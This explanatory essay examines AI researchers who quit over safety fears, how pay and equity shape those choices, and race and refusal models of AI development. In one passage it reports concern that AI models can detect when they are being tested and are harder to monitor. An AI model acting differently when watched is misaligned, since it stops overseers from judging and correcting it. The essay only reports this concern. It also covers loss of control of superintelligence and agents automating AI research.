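Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, left in April 2024. He thought the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) but wasn't ready for the consequences. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that colleagues who focused on AGI safety were losing influence. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

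Jan Leike left OpenAI a month after Kokotajlo. Leike and Sutskever had led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Steven Adler, a safety lead who had spent four years at OpenAI, left late in 2024. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler blamed the race between AI developers more than the company. He argued that even a developer that wants to be responsible has to speed up when others cut corners.

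Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, according to CNN (2026). His two-page letter warned that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most.

| Person | Employer and date | Work | Known cost | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | Basic research | Little apparent | Public warnings about AI |
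| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance | Risked most of his family's wealth but kept it | Forecasting at a nonprofit |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety | Undisclosed | Safety research at Anthropic |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, late 2024 | Safety | Undisclosed | Independent writing on AI safety |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety | Undisclosed | Planned to study poetry |
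| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Capability (pretraining) | All his Anthropic shares | Said he was leaving the industry |

Leike, Adler and Sharma worked on making AI safer, and Kokotajlo worked on how to govern it. They could presumably have done capability research, but they weren't doing it even before they resigned. When they left, the companies lost their warnings and advice, and some reputation. If the companies became less careful without them, the resignations could even have increased the risk, although the publicity may have made up for it.

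Leaving an AI developer also doesn't usually mean leaving AI development. Fortune (2024) described Leike's new role at Anthropic as basically the same job. Besides Kokotajlo, Goldman names ten people who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including Leike and Sutskever. At least six of the ten signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later as employees of AI developers: four at Anthropic, one at Thinking Machines and one at Safe Superintelligence. William Saunders, who joined Kokotajlo in criticising OpenAI's opposition to a California safety bill, also signed as an Anthropic employee. These people may have improved the companies they joined, but they were choosing between developers, and the field would still build advanced AI even if every worried researcher moved to the most careful developer.

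### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon comes closest to the refusal that the argument from conscience predicts. He was a capability researcher who thought the work too dangerous, and he said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also gave up his Anthropic shares when he left.

His complaint was mainly about the future. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped justify pushing on. He finally made up his mind because of this pressure combined with AI models that are becoming harder to monitor and can detect when researchers are testing them.

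His post had 169 million views by September 13 (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), 28 times as many as Leike's. It urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", but did not ask them all to resign. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Coxon thought agreements between US companies to pace their work had become more feasible since the attack on Hugging Face, though he did not think the country was on track to prevent a global race.

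He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before he left. Marks and Evan Hubinger had signed it too, and they backed his warning but stayed. Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

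The three men agreed about the danger but made different choices, and the differences in their work may explain why. Coxon's work made models more capable, so *d* in the decision rule (the change in risk from taking part) was probably positive for him. Hubinger and Marks do safety research, so *d* may well be negative for them.

The pretraining researchers who signed the statement and carried on can't use that defence, unless they think their work keeps a careful company in front. Many may think that somebody else would do the job if they left. Others may expect great benefits from AI, or not want to give up the pay. Some have doubts without acting on them. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* mentions an Anthropic researcher who told the New Yorker that he often wonders whether "maybe we should just stop". Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI,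 posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

Kokotajlo offered a less flattering explanation in 2024. He said that what people at a company consider reasonable depends on their incentives and on what most of their colleagues think, so it is no surprise when they conclude that humanity will be better off if their company wins. He is a critic with a grievance, but his explanation is plausible. Employees of several rival companies could all reach that conclusion about their own company, and at most one group could be right.

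Coxon's warning has so far changed what leaders say more than who does the work. Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but, as paddo points out, he then published a plan to keep building. The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Christiano, who once led alignment work there, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and thinks most people could die as a result. He evidently thought joining the board was a better response than staying away.

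In his second essay on pacing, published on November 30, Amodei proposes laws that would place evaluators inside the companies and limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, as Mowshowitz outlines in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Lifland, who works at the nonprofit Kokotajlo now leads, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement.

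Amodei's condition is the important one for predicting behaviour, because a person who would stop only if convinced that safety is impossible can keep working at a 10 or 25 percent risk as long as a solution still seems achievable. Hubinger's worry that the company isn't on track doesn't meet that condition. By early December, no wave of public resignations by capability researchers seems to have followed Coxon's.

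### People the record misses

A list of famous resignations leaves out people who left quietly. Kokotajlo said that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described this as "people sort of individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. If even half of those who left went mainly out of fear or disillusion, quiet departures outnumbered the ones that made headlines.

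Capability researchers may also leave quietly. The three largest developers together had about 26,000 employees in July 2026. If a tenth of them left in a year, which would be normal for technology companies, there would be 2,600 departures. Fifty of those people could leave for reasons of conscience without anyone outside noticing. That would be many times the number of known cases, but only about one in 500 employees.

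Headlines can also overstate how many researchers leave out of fear. In the week Sharma resigned, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and two founders of xAI left with friendly farewells, although Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Commentators grouped these exits into a single wave of alarm. Hitzig did act on conscience, but her concerns were users' privacy and the company's incentives. The xAI founders gave no sign of fearing the technology.

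People who never applied, such as a university researcher who fears a catastrophe and ignores every recruiter from OpenAI, are even harder to count. Among the roughly one thousand respondents to the 2023 survey who saw a risk of at least 10 percent, there could be hundreds of them or almost none, since most academics have other reasons to stay in their jobs. If there are many, conscience keeps more people out of capability research than the resignations suggest, and the developers' hiring figures already reflect their absence.

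Researchers who stayed are easier to count, and they are the large majority. Of the 546 Anthropic employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening of July 28, Coxon is the only one publicly known to have quit over the danger. If 5 percent of them, about 27 people, had done so by December, journalists would probably have found several, given how much attention a single resignation received.

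A survey could reduce the uncertainty by asking researchers whether they had ever turned down, left or avoided capability work because of its risks, and what they did instead. It would have to include people who don't work at AI developers. It should also ask what respondents gave up, because a researcher who has never had an offer from an AI developer can honestly say she would never work at one.

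## Does money draw capable people towards advanced AI or away from it?

Most people who could build advanced AI could also do well in other professions. If those professions paid better, many of these people might never work on AI, whatever they thought of the danger. That was roughly the situation twenty years ago, but it mostly isn't now, because AI developers pay more than almost any other employer.

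### Relative pay since 2005

In 2005, the obvious choices for a gifted mathematician who wanted to be rich were finance and internet companies. James Simons, a former mathematics professor who founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, made about $1.5 billion that year, by the magazine Alpha's estimate. Google's 2004 stock market listing made about 1,000 people rich on paper, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report. Hardly any employer at the time would pay someone to work on human-level AI.

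By 2015 large companies were competing for specialists in neural networks. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing. In 2025 OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per worker across a staff of about 4,000, TechSpot reports. That was seven times Google's inflation-adjusted average in 2003 and 34 times the typical level at 18 other technology companies before they went public.

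| Around | AI research | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $85,000 (median US computer research scientist, 2004) | $521,000 (Goldman Sachs average, 2005) |
| 2015 | $345,000 (DeepMind average, 2016) | $345,000 (Goldman Sachs average, 2015) |
| 2026 | $1.5 million in stock alone (OpenAI average, 2025) | $360,000 (Goldman Sachs average, 2024) |

The comparison is rough because the first AI figure is a median from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the others are averages, which a few very high earners pull up. Stock is also riskier than salary. But these differences are far too small to explain the change.

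Some finance firms pay more than Goldman Sachs. Jane Street, a trading firm that hires many mathematicians, spent about $900,000 per employee on pay in 2023, and its trading revenue roughly doubled the following year. Someone who could get a job there may still have little financial reason to prefer AI. For a strong but not exceptional programmer, though, AI companies are now probably the best-paying employers available.

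Even in 2005, better-paid careers gave less protection against the development of advanced AI than they seemed to. A programmer who joined Google instead of an AI project kept her skills and could switch to AI once the pay improved, so the better-paid jobs only delayed some people's entry into the field. Google's advertising profits also paid for much of the AI research of the 2010s.

### Offers, and people who refused them

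Salaries at AI developers are high even without stock. Anthropic has advertised base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). OpenAI also gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses worth several million dollars each in August 2025 (CTech).

The largest offers went to a few researchers rivals wanted to hire away. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines, refused a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years.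 Meta disputed that description. Tulloch joined Meta about two months later.

Some people refused such offers for good. Sutskever said he had turned down offers of several times his OpenAI pay, and that others had done the same. Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI co-founder, told Wired in 2016 that rivals' "borderline crazy" offers had put him off because they seemed partly intended to stop OpenAI from existing. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that many of his employees had rejected offers from Meta because they were committed to Anthropic's mission.

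These refusals show that many top researchers don't simply take the highest offer, but not that they would decline to build advanced AI, since all of them chose one developer over another. Many who turned Meta down probably also ended up richer for it. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in its last funding round before Meta's 2025 recruiting drive, and its listing in November 2026 valued it at about 24 times as much, a large gain even after allowing for the new shares issued in between.

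### What staff own

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offering price of $83. News reports put the average stake of its roughly 5,300 employees at about $44 million. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million. If so, the median stake was probably closer to $10 million than to the average.

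The total also mixes two kinds of award. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, which for Anthropic's staff averages $2.91. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share later, usually if the person still works there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports about 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion stock units, based on the company's prospectus. None of the stock units had vested on the day of the listing, meaning employees had not yet worked long enough to collect them. At $83 each, those units are worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. Some of the options may be unvested as well.

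Employees can't sell all their Anthropic stock at once. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and another 35 percent after the company's 2026 results. Meanwhile, the share price fell from $111.50 at the open to $88.30 at the next day's close, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

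Many OpenAI employees have already sold shares for cash, although the company hasn't listed yet. In October 2025 about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of shares, 36氪 reports. About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest averaged $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for two years could take part. By August 2026 OpenAI had used its own money to buy another $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, and Altman told staff in June 2026 to expect it within a year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026).

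These sales are a crude test of whether money keeps worried people in their jobs. Someone with $8 million doesn't need a salary, so if many of the 600 had been staying only until they could afford to leave, a wave of resignations should have followed in 2026. None is publicly known, though some people may have left quietly and others may be waiting for the listing. There will be a second test in 2027, as Anthropic's staff become free to sell more of their shares.

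### Leaving a year early

Unvested equity is company stock that an employee has been promised but will lose if they leave before a set date. Many technology companies spread each award over four years and hand over none of it until the end of the first year, so someone who leaves after ten months gets nothing.

Suppose a researcher joined a company when its shares were worth $20 and was promised 48,000 of them, with 12,000 vesting each year. Three years later the price is $83, her 36,000 vested shares are worth about $3 million, and she is thinking of leaving because the work frightens her. If she leaves now, she loses the last 12,000 shares, which were worth $240,000 when she joined and are now worth $996,000. If her next job also pays $200,000 less in salary, leaving a year early costs her about $1.2 million before tax.

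Under the decision rule, the building job is therefore worth $1.2 million more to her than her outside option. She leaves only if her moral cost plus *dL*, the value she puts on her effect on the risk, exceeds that threshold. If the share price had stayed at $20, the threshold would have been $440,000. The company's success has nearly tripled it, though neither the work nor the danger has changed.

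Employers commonly make new awards before the old ones run out, so even if she waits out the year, she may have another million to lose by leaving.

The loss matters less to people who are already rich. A colleague with $40 million who gives up the same $996,000 in unvested equity loses about 2.5 percent of his wealth, while a newcomer like Jacob Coxon gives up everything he was promised. Early employees can therefore best afford to leave, and many of them probably know the most about how to train a leading model.

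A company-wide pause would cost her more than leaving. If her employer stopped capability research on its own and the share price halved, her 48,000 shares would lose about $2 million in value, twice what she would lose in stock by resigning. Colleagues who see no danger would also lose money on their shares. She could limit her loss by selling her vested shares beforehand, which a listing makes easier, but her unvested shares would still lose value.

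*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, argues that employees' incentives give companies a strong reason never to pause AGI work. A pause would most affect capability researchers, who tend to have high status and long-standing connections in the company. They could turn other staff against the decision or take their knowledge to a rival that hadn't paused. The company would then lose its lead, and the work would continue elsewhere.

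When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within days. The dismissal had put at risk a share sale that would have valued the company at $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's poor explanation surely mattered too. The episode showed how quickly staff could overturn a decision they disliked.

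One commenter on the forum post suggests paying people mainly in money that would keep its value if capability work stopped, and another wants companies to buy back shares already awarded. OpenAI's $7 billion share purchase has a little of this effect, but the company made it to prepare for a listing, and it covered less than 1 percent of the company at a valuation of $852 billion. Employees may also not want to sell. 金融界 reports that Anthropic staff sold less in an early 2026 share sale than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors wanted to buy, possibly because staff expected a better price after the listing.

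An industry-wide pause would hurt each company less than pausing alone, since rivals could not hire its researchers to continue the work. It would probably still lower share prices. Employees' support for such a pause is more credible because it could cost them millions of dollars.

### The price of a moral objection

Economists have tried to measure how much more pay people want to do work they think is wrong. Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, asked graduating students in the 1990s to choose between pairs of jobs with the same pay and conditions. In one pair, they could write advertisements for the American Cancer Society or for Camel cigarettes. About 88 percent preferred the cancer charity. To switch, they wanted a median of $15,000 more a year and an average of about $24,000. For a lawyer's job at the National Rifle Association instead of the Sierra Club, an environmental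 group, the median was $10,000 and the average about $37,000.

The averages are far above the medians because a minority wanted very large sums. This fits the idea that most people would set aside a moral objection for enough money, while a few would require a very large sum or refuse any amount. But the choices were hypothetical, so the students may have overstated their scruples.

It is also unclear how to apply these figures to AI, because the dollar value people put on their moral objections may be fixed or may rise with income. Fifteen thousand dollars was perhaps half of a new graduate's salary at the time, and half of an AI researcher's pay could be a million dollars. If the value rises in proportion to income, moral objections could still outweigh a lot of equity. If it is fixed, AI developers can easily afford to compensate for it, since $15,000 is trivial beside a $1.5 million stock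 award.

*Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), by Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber, combines administrative data on pay with surveys that asked people how immoral they consider different kinds of work. It finds that work seen as more immoral tends to pay more. Wage data alone can't show that the immorality causes the higher pay, since a tobacco company may also demand longer hours or rarer skills. The paper addresses this with laboratory experiments that vary the morality of the work itself. The experiments support its two main ideas, that immoral work pays more because of its immorality and that the people least troubled by acting immorally are the ones who take it.

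This second effect is called sorting. Suppose ten equally skilled researchers differ only in their moral cost of taking part, which runs from zero for the first to $900,000 for the tenth in steps of $100,000. A company that needs four of them has to pay a premium of $300,000, just enough to recruit the fourth. The other three would have joined for less. The average moral cost is $450,000 among all ten but only $150,000 among the four who join.

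A company built this way has fewer people who will object to a dangerous project or warn outsiders about it. Each scrupulous person who resigns makes the problem slightly worse. If the company doubled to eight people, it would have to pay a premium of $700,000, and the average moral cost among its staff would rise to $350,000. Rapid hiring at high pay can therefore bring in more reluctant people, who then have a lot of money to lose by acting on their doubts.

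Scarce skills and soaring share prices are enough to explain high pay at AI developers, so the pay doesn't prove that these companies are compensating people for moral discomfort. Sorting people by moral discomfort also differs from sorting them by fear of AI, because someone who fears AI may feel little discomfort if they believe that working at a careful company helps.

Money can also change who applies. Amodei has privately worried that some new hires come for the money and not the mission, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Mills reports that every applicant goes through a culture interview, where the questions reportedly include how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Fore quotes an anonymous post in which one candidate admitted that he would not be happy. The question probably removes only a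 few blunt people, because the preferred answer is obvious and some candidates spend over $4,000 on coaching for the interviews.

### Attractions other than money

Scientists often accept lower pay for more interesting work. Scott Stern, an economist at MIT, measured this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), using job offers made to biologists finishing postdoctoral positions. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists get offers with both higher pay and more freedom, which would obscure the tradeoff in a comparison between people. Employers that let researchers publish in scientific journals offered roughly 25 percent less than those that didn't.

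In AI, a taste for science often draws people towards companies rather than universities, because the most interesting experiments may need more chips than any university has. The size of the pay gap also matters. A researcher who left a $2 million job for a $200,000 university post would take a 90 percent pay cut, far more than Stern's biologists gave up.

Top researchers say they care deeply about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach, according to Axios. A recruiter described their motive as partly money and "some ego about changing the world". These motives besides money help explain why high pay alone doesn't keep researchers at a company. Several of Meta's highly paid recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

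Colleagues are part of the attraction, since research at this scale depends on teams that trust each other. Even people who want a change tend to stay within the field. Lilian Weng, for example, left Thinking Machines in the summer of 2026, saying that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Within days, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors.

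Some researchers also fear that their skills will soon lose value as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed. This fear gives researchers a financial reason not to take a break. A surgeon who takes a year off can expect to earn about as much when she returns, but an AI researcher may think she is giving up one of the last few years in which anyone will pay so much for her work. Researchers who expect AI to advance very quickly have the most reason to think this, and many of them are also the most worried about where it will lead.

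## How much would AI development slow if some researchers refused?

Researchers who decline to build advanced AI, whether out of conscience or for a better job, may slow its development very little. If any one of many teams could build it alone, a single team that carries on cancels the effect of everyone else's refusal. But if the work takes many people with scarce skills, each person who stays away slows it a little. AI development has features of both cases, because several companies are close to the leading edge and each needs a large skilled staff.

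### When one team is enough

Suppose 50 teams could each build a dangerous system, and each independently refuses with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so at least one team almost certainly builds it, even though about nine in ten refuse. Each team would have to refuse with probability 0.986 for there to be even a 50 percent chance that nobody builds it.

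The result depends heavily on the number of teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a count of 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries in 2020, but few of those could pay for the largest training runs. Adding Anthropic and xAI to the six developers whose staff Scher and colleagues counted gives eight. If each of the eight independently refused with probability 0.9, the chance that all refused would be 43 percent. Much of refusal's effect therefore depends on the high cost of chips, and that effect would shrink if more teams could afford to compete.

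The calculation also assumes that each team decides independently. Suppose instead that there is a 90 percent chance of a warning clear enough to stop every team, and that no team stops without it. Each team still has a 90 percent chance of refusing, but the chance that all 50 refuse is now also 90 percent. A shared warning or a binding agreement can therefore stop every team, which independent refusals would almost never do.

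Even when several agents all want what is best for everyone, they will launch too many bad projects as a group if each can launch one alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each agent estimates a project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group.

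If *V* is the project's true value and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors in the agents' estimates of it, the chance that at least one of *N* agents goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one does is 58 percent with five agents and 75 percent with eight.

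The unilateralist's curse only partly describes AI developers. They profit from going ahead, and self-interest is a separate problem from the curse. Their errors also aren't independent, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. This makes it less likely that one developer will be alone in its optimism, but more likely that they will all make the same mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask how good the project would look if everyone else had judged it a bad idea, or should defer to a majority vote. They also note that a vote among people able to carry out a project may favour going ahead, because those who think it is bad may never have acquired the skills. A vote among AI researchers would have this bias if many people who fear the technology had never entered the field.

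The curse can also work in reverse. When a project needs everyone's participation, the most pessimistic person can stop it, even if the others are right that it is worthwhile. If a few researchers were indispensable, their refusals could block a system that would have done more good than harm.

Some people think unilateral action is usually good, judging by the title of a forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most others with the same access presumably opposed it. An AI researcher who publishes a warning also acts unilaterally. But the damage from a bad leak is usually limited, unlike extinction, which nobody could undo.

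### When the work needs many people

Research output usually grows more slowly than the number of researchers, because people duplicate one another's work and compete for the same equipment. In a simple model, output is proportional to *N*ᵃ, where *N* is the number of equally good researchers and *a* is between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.5 and 20 percent of the researchers leave, output falls to 0.8⁰·⁵, or about 89 percent, of its former level. A project that would have taken two years then takes almost three months longer.

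| Share who leave | Cut in output if *a* = 0.3 | If *a* = 0.5 | If *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 10.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 29.3% | 50% |

Output falls more if the people who leave are exceptionally productive. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 researchers each do ten times as much as an ordinary colleague, so that the whole group is worth 1,450 ordinary researchers. With *a* still at 0.5, losing those 50 cuts output by 19 percent, while losing 200 ordinary researchers cuts it by just 7 percent. If 200 people leave, including all 50 of the most productive, the cut is 26 percent.

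Companies would respond by offering more money. At first they would mostly bid for the same researchers, but over a few years high pay would also attract physicists and programmers who could learn the work. If newcomers replaced half of the 20 percent who left, output would fall by 5 percent instead of 11, so refusals of this kind delay the technology but don't prevent it.

Researchers also control only part of what makes AI better. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Growth in computing power contributed even more to the models' improvement.

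Halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months is equivalent to one and a half doublings of computing each year. If the computing used for training also quadruples each year, that adds two doublings, for a total of 3.5. Cutting research output by 11 percent would shrink only the gains from research, lowering the total to about 3.34, so progress would slow by less than 5 percent. This probably understates the effect of losing researchers, since they also make the larger training runs work.

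If researchers refused to work on one project, their employer could give its chips to another. A similar shift occurred at OpenAI when it restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The computing allocated to one kind of Astra training fell by a further 59 percent the following week, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline.

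### What happened after key people left

OpenAI has survived several important departures. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left around the end of 2020 and, with several colleagues, founded Anthropic, which became another leading developer. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024. That December, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on an index of AI capability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Google DeepMind took the lead in March 2025, but OpenAI regained it in April. The best scores on the index had been rising by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. They then rose by 14 points a year.

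The people who left may still have been important. Sutskever's earlier work may have contributed to the later models, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have done if he had stayed. Frequent departures can also interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues, as Axios notes. But OpenAI remained among the leaders despite any slowdown.

Most well-known moves are also between developers. For example, Noam Shazeer went from Google to OpenAI in 2026, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went from Google to Anthropic. Skilled people have not left AI altogether in large numbers, so we can't yet observe what would happen if they did.

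### When only the cautious withdraw

Refusals can also change who builds advanced AI first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the race to build it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Taking care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

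How much safety the teams choose depends on their enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *D*, and winning is then worth about *s* − *D* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up holds back only if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *D*, which means that *s* can't exceed *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is larger than *e*.

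For example, give three teams called A, B and C capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and set *e* at 0.5.

| Teams still racing | Leader's margin | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| A and C (B withdraws) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| B and C (A withdraws) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the model, the leader has more time to be careful if the runner-up withdraws, but the danger doubles if the leader itself leaves the race, because the remaining teams are almost level. Resignations from the leading team, A, have a similar effect. If enough people left to lower its capability from 0.9 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 60 percent. These percentages are extreme because the model assumes that any team taking no safety precautions always causes a disaster, but the increase is still a concern for anyone thinking of leaving the front-runner.

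More teams and more enmity can both increase the danger in the model. Surprisingly, so can better information about rivals' progress.

Leads between developers seem to be small. In Epoch AI's index, Google DeepMind's model of March 2025 was about 2 points ahead of OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI's next model was about 2.4 points ahead of Google's. At a rate of 14 points a year, those leads equal seven to nine weeks of progress, and the margins of error overlap. If the leading company had stopped in the spring of 2025, it would probably have delayed the best available AI by only a couple of months.

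Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that every team had the same attitude to risk, but real developers differ. Suppose three equally strong companies are building systems that would carry a 5, 15 and 25 percent risk of disaster, an average of 15 percent. If the most careful company withdraws, the average rises to 20 percent. The other two would have to cut their risks by a quarter to bring it back to 15 percent. They might do so if they felt less rushed, or if safety researchers made good use of the delay.

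An experiment suggests that fear of falling behind can lead people to choose unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a personal risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices, which also depended on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they feared falling behind. The experiment is only a loose guide to AI companies, because participants risked only their own payoffs, not other people's lives.

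Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that a pause by one company would change which company leads without getting everyone else to deliberate, and that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. That conclusion suits Anthropic, but the small leads in Epoch's index support the claim that the leader would change.

The best reply is that rivals react to one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. If so, a company or country that slows down may reduce the pressure on others to race. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so slowing down might still have this effect. But restraint reassures a rival only if the rival notices and believes it, which is unlikely when one researcher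 quietly leaves.

### Automation and the power to refuse

A researcher's refusal slows AI development less if software can do that person's work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI agents completed unaided 46 percent of assigned research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over.

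OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. The question was hypothetical, but a manager who would make that trade has less reason to worry about a few resignations.

Suppose 1,000 researchers direct agents that do as much work as another 3,000 people would. If 200 of the researchers leave and their colleagues take over the agents, the company loses a twentieth of its total labour. If *a* is 0.5, output falls by 2.5 percent. Without agents, the same departures would reduce output by 11 percent. The company can also use spare chips to run more agents.

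This example assumes that agents can do everything people do. If people and agents do different jobs, refusal slows development more. To estimate how AI affects research, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a standard economic formula in which output equals (code)ᵝ × (other work)¹⁻ᵝ. The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. If β is 0.5 and agents produce ten times as much code, output rises to about 3.2 times its earlier level. If a fifth of the people then leave and the other work falls by a fifth, output drops by 11 percent, however much code the agents write. The company would still be working 2.8 times as fast as before it had agents.

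There is good evidence that human judgement still limits progress. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed.

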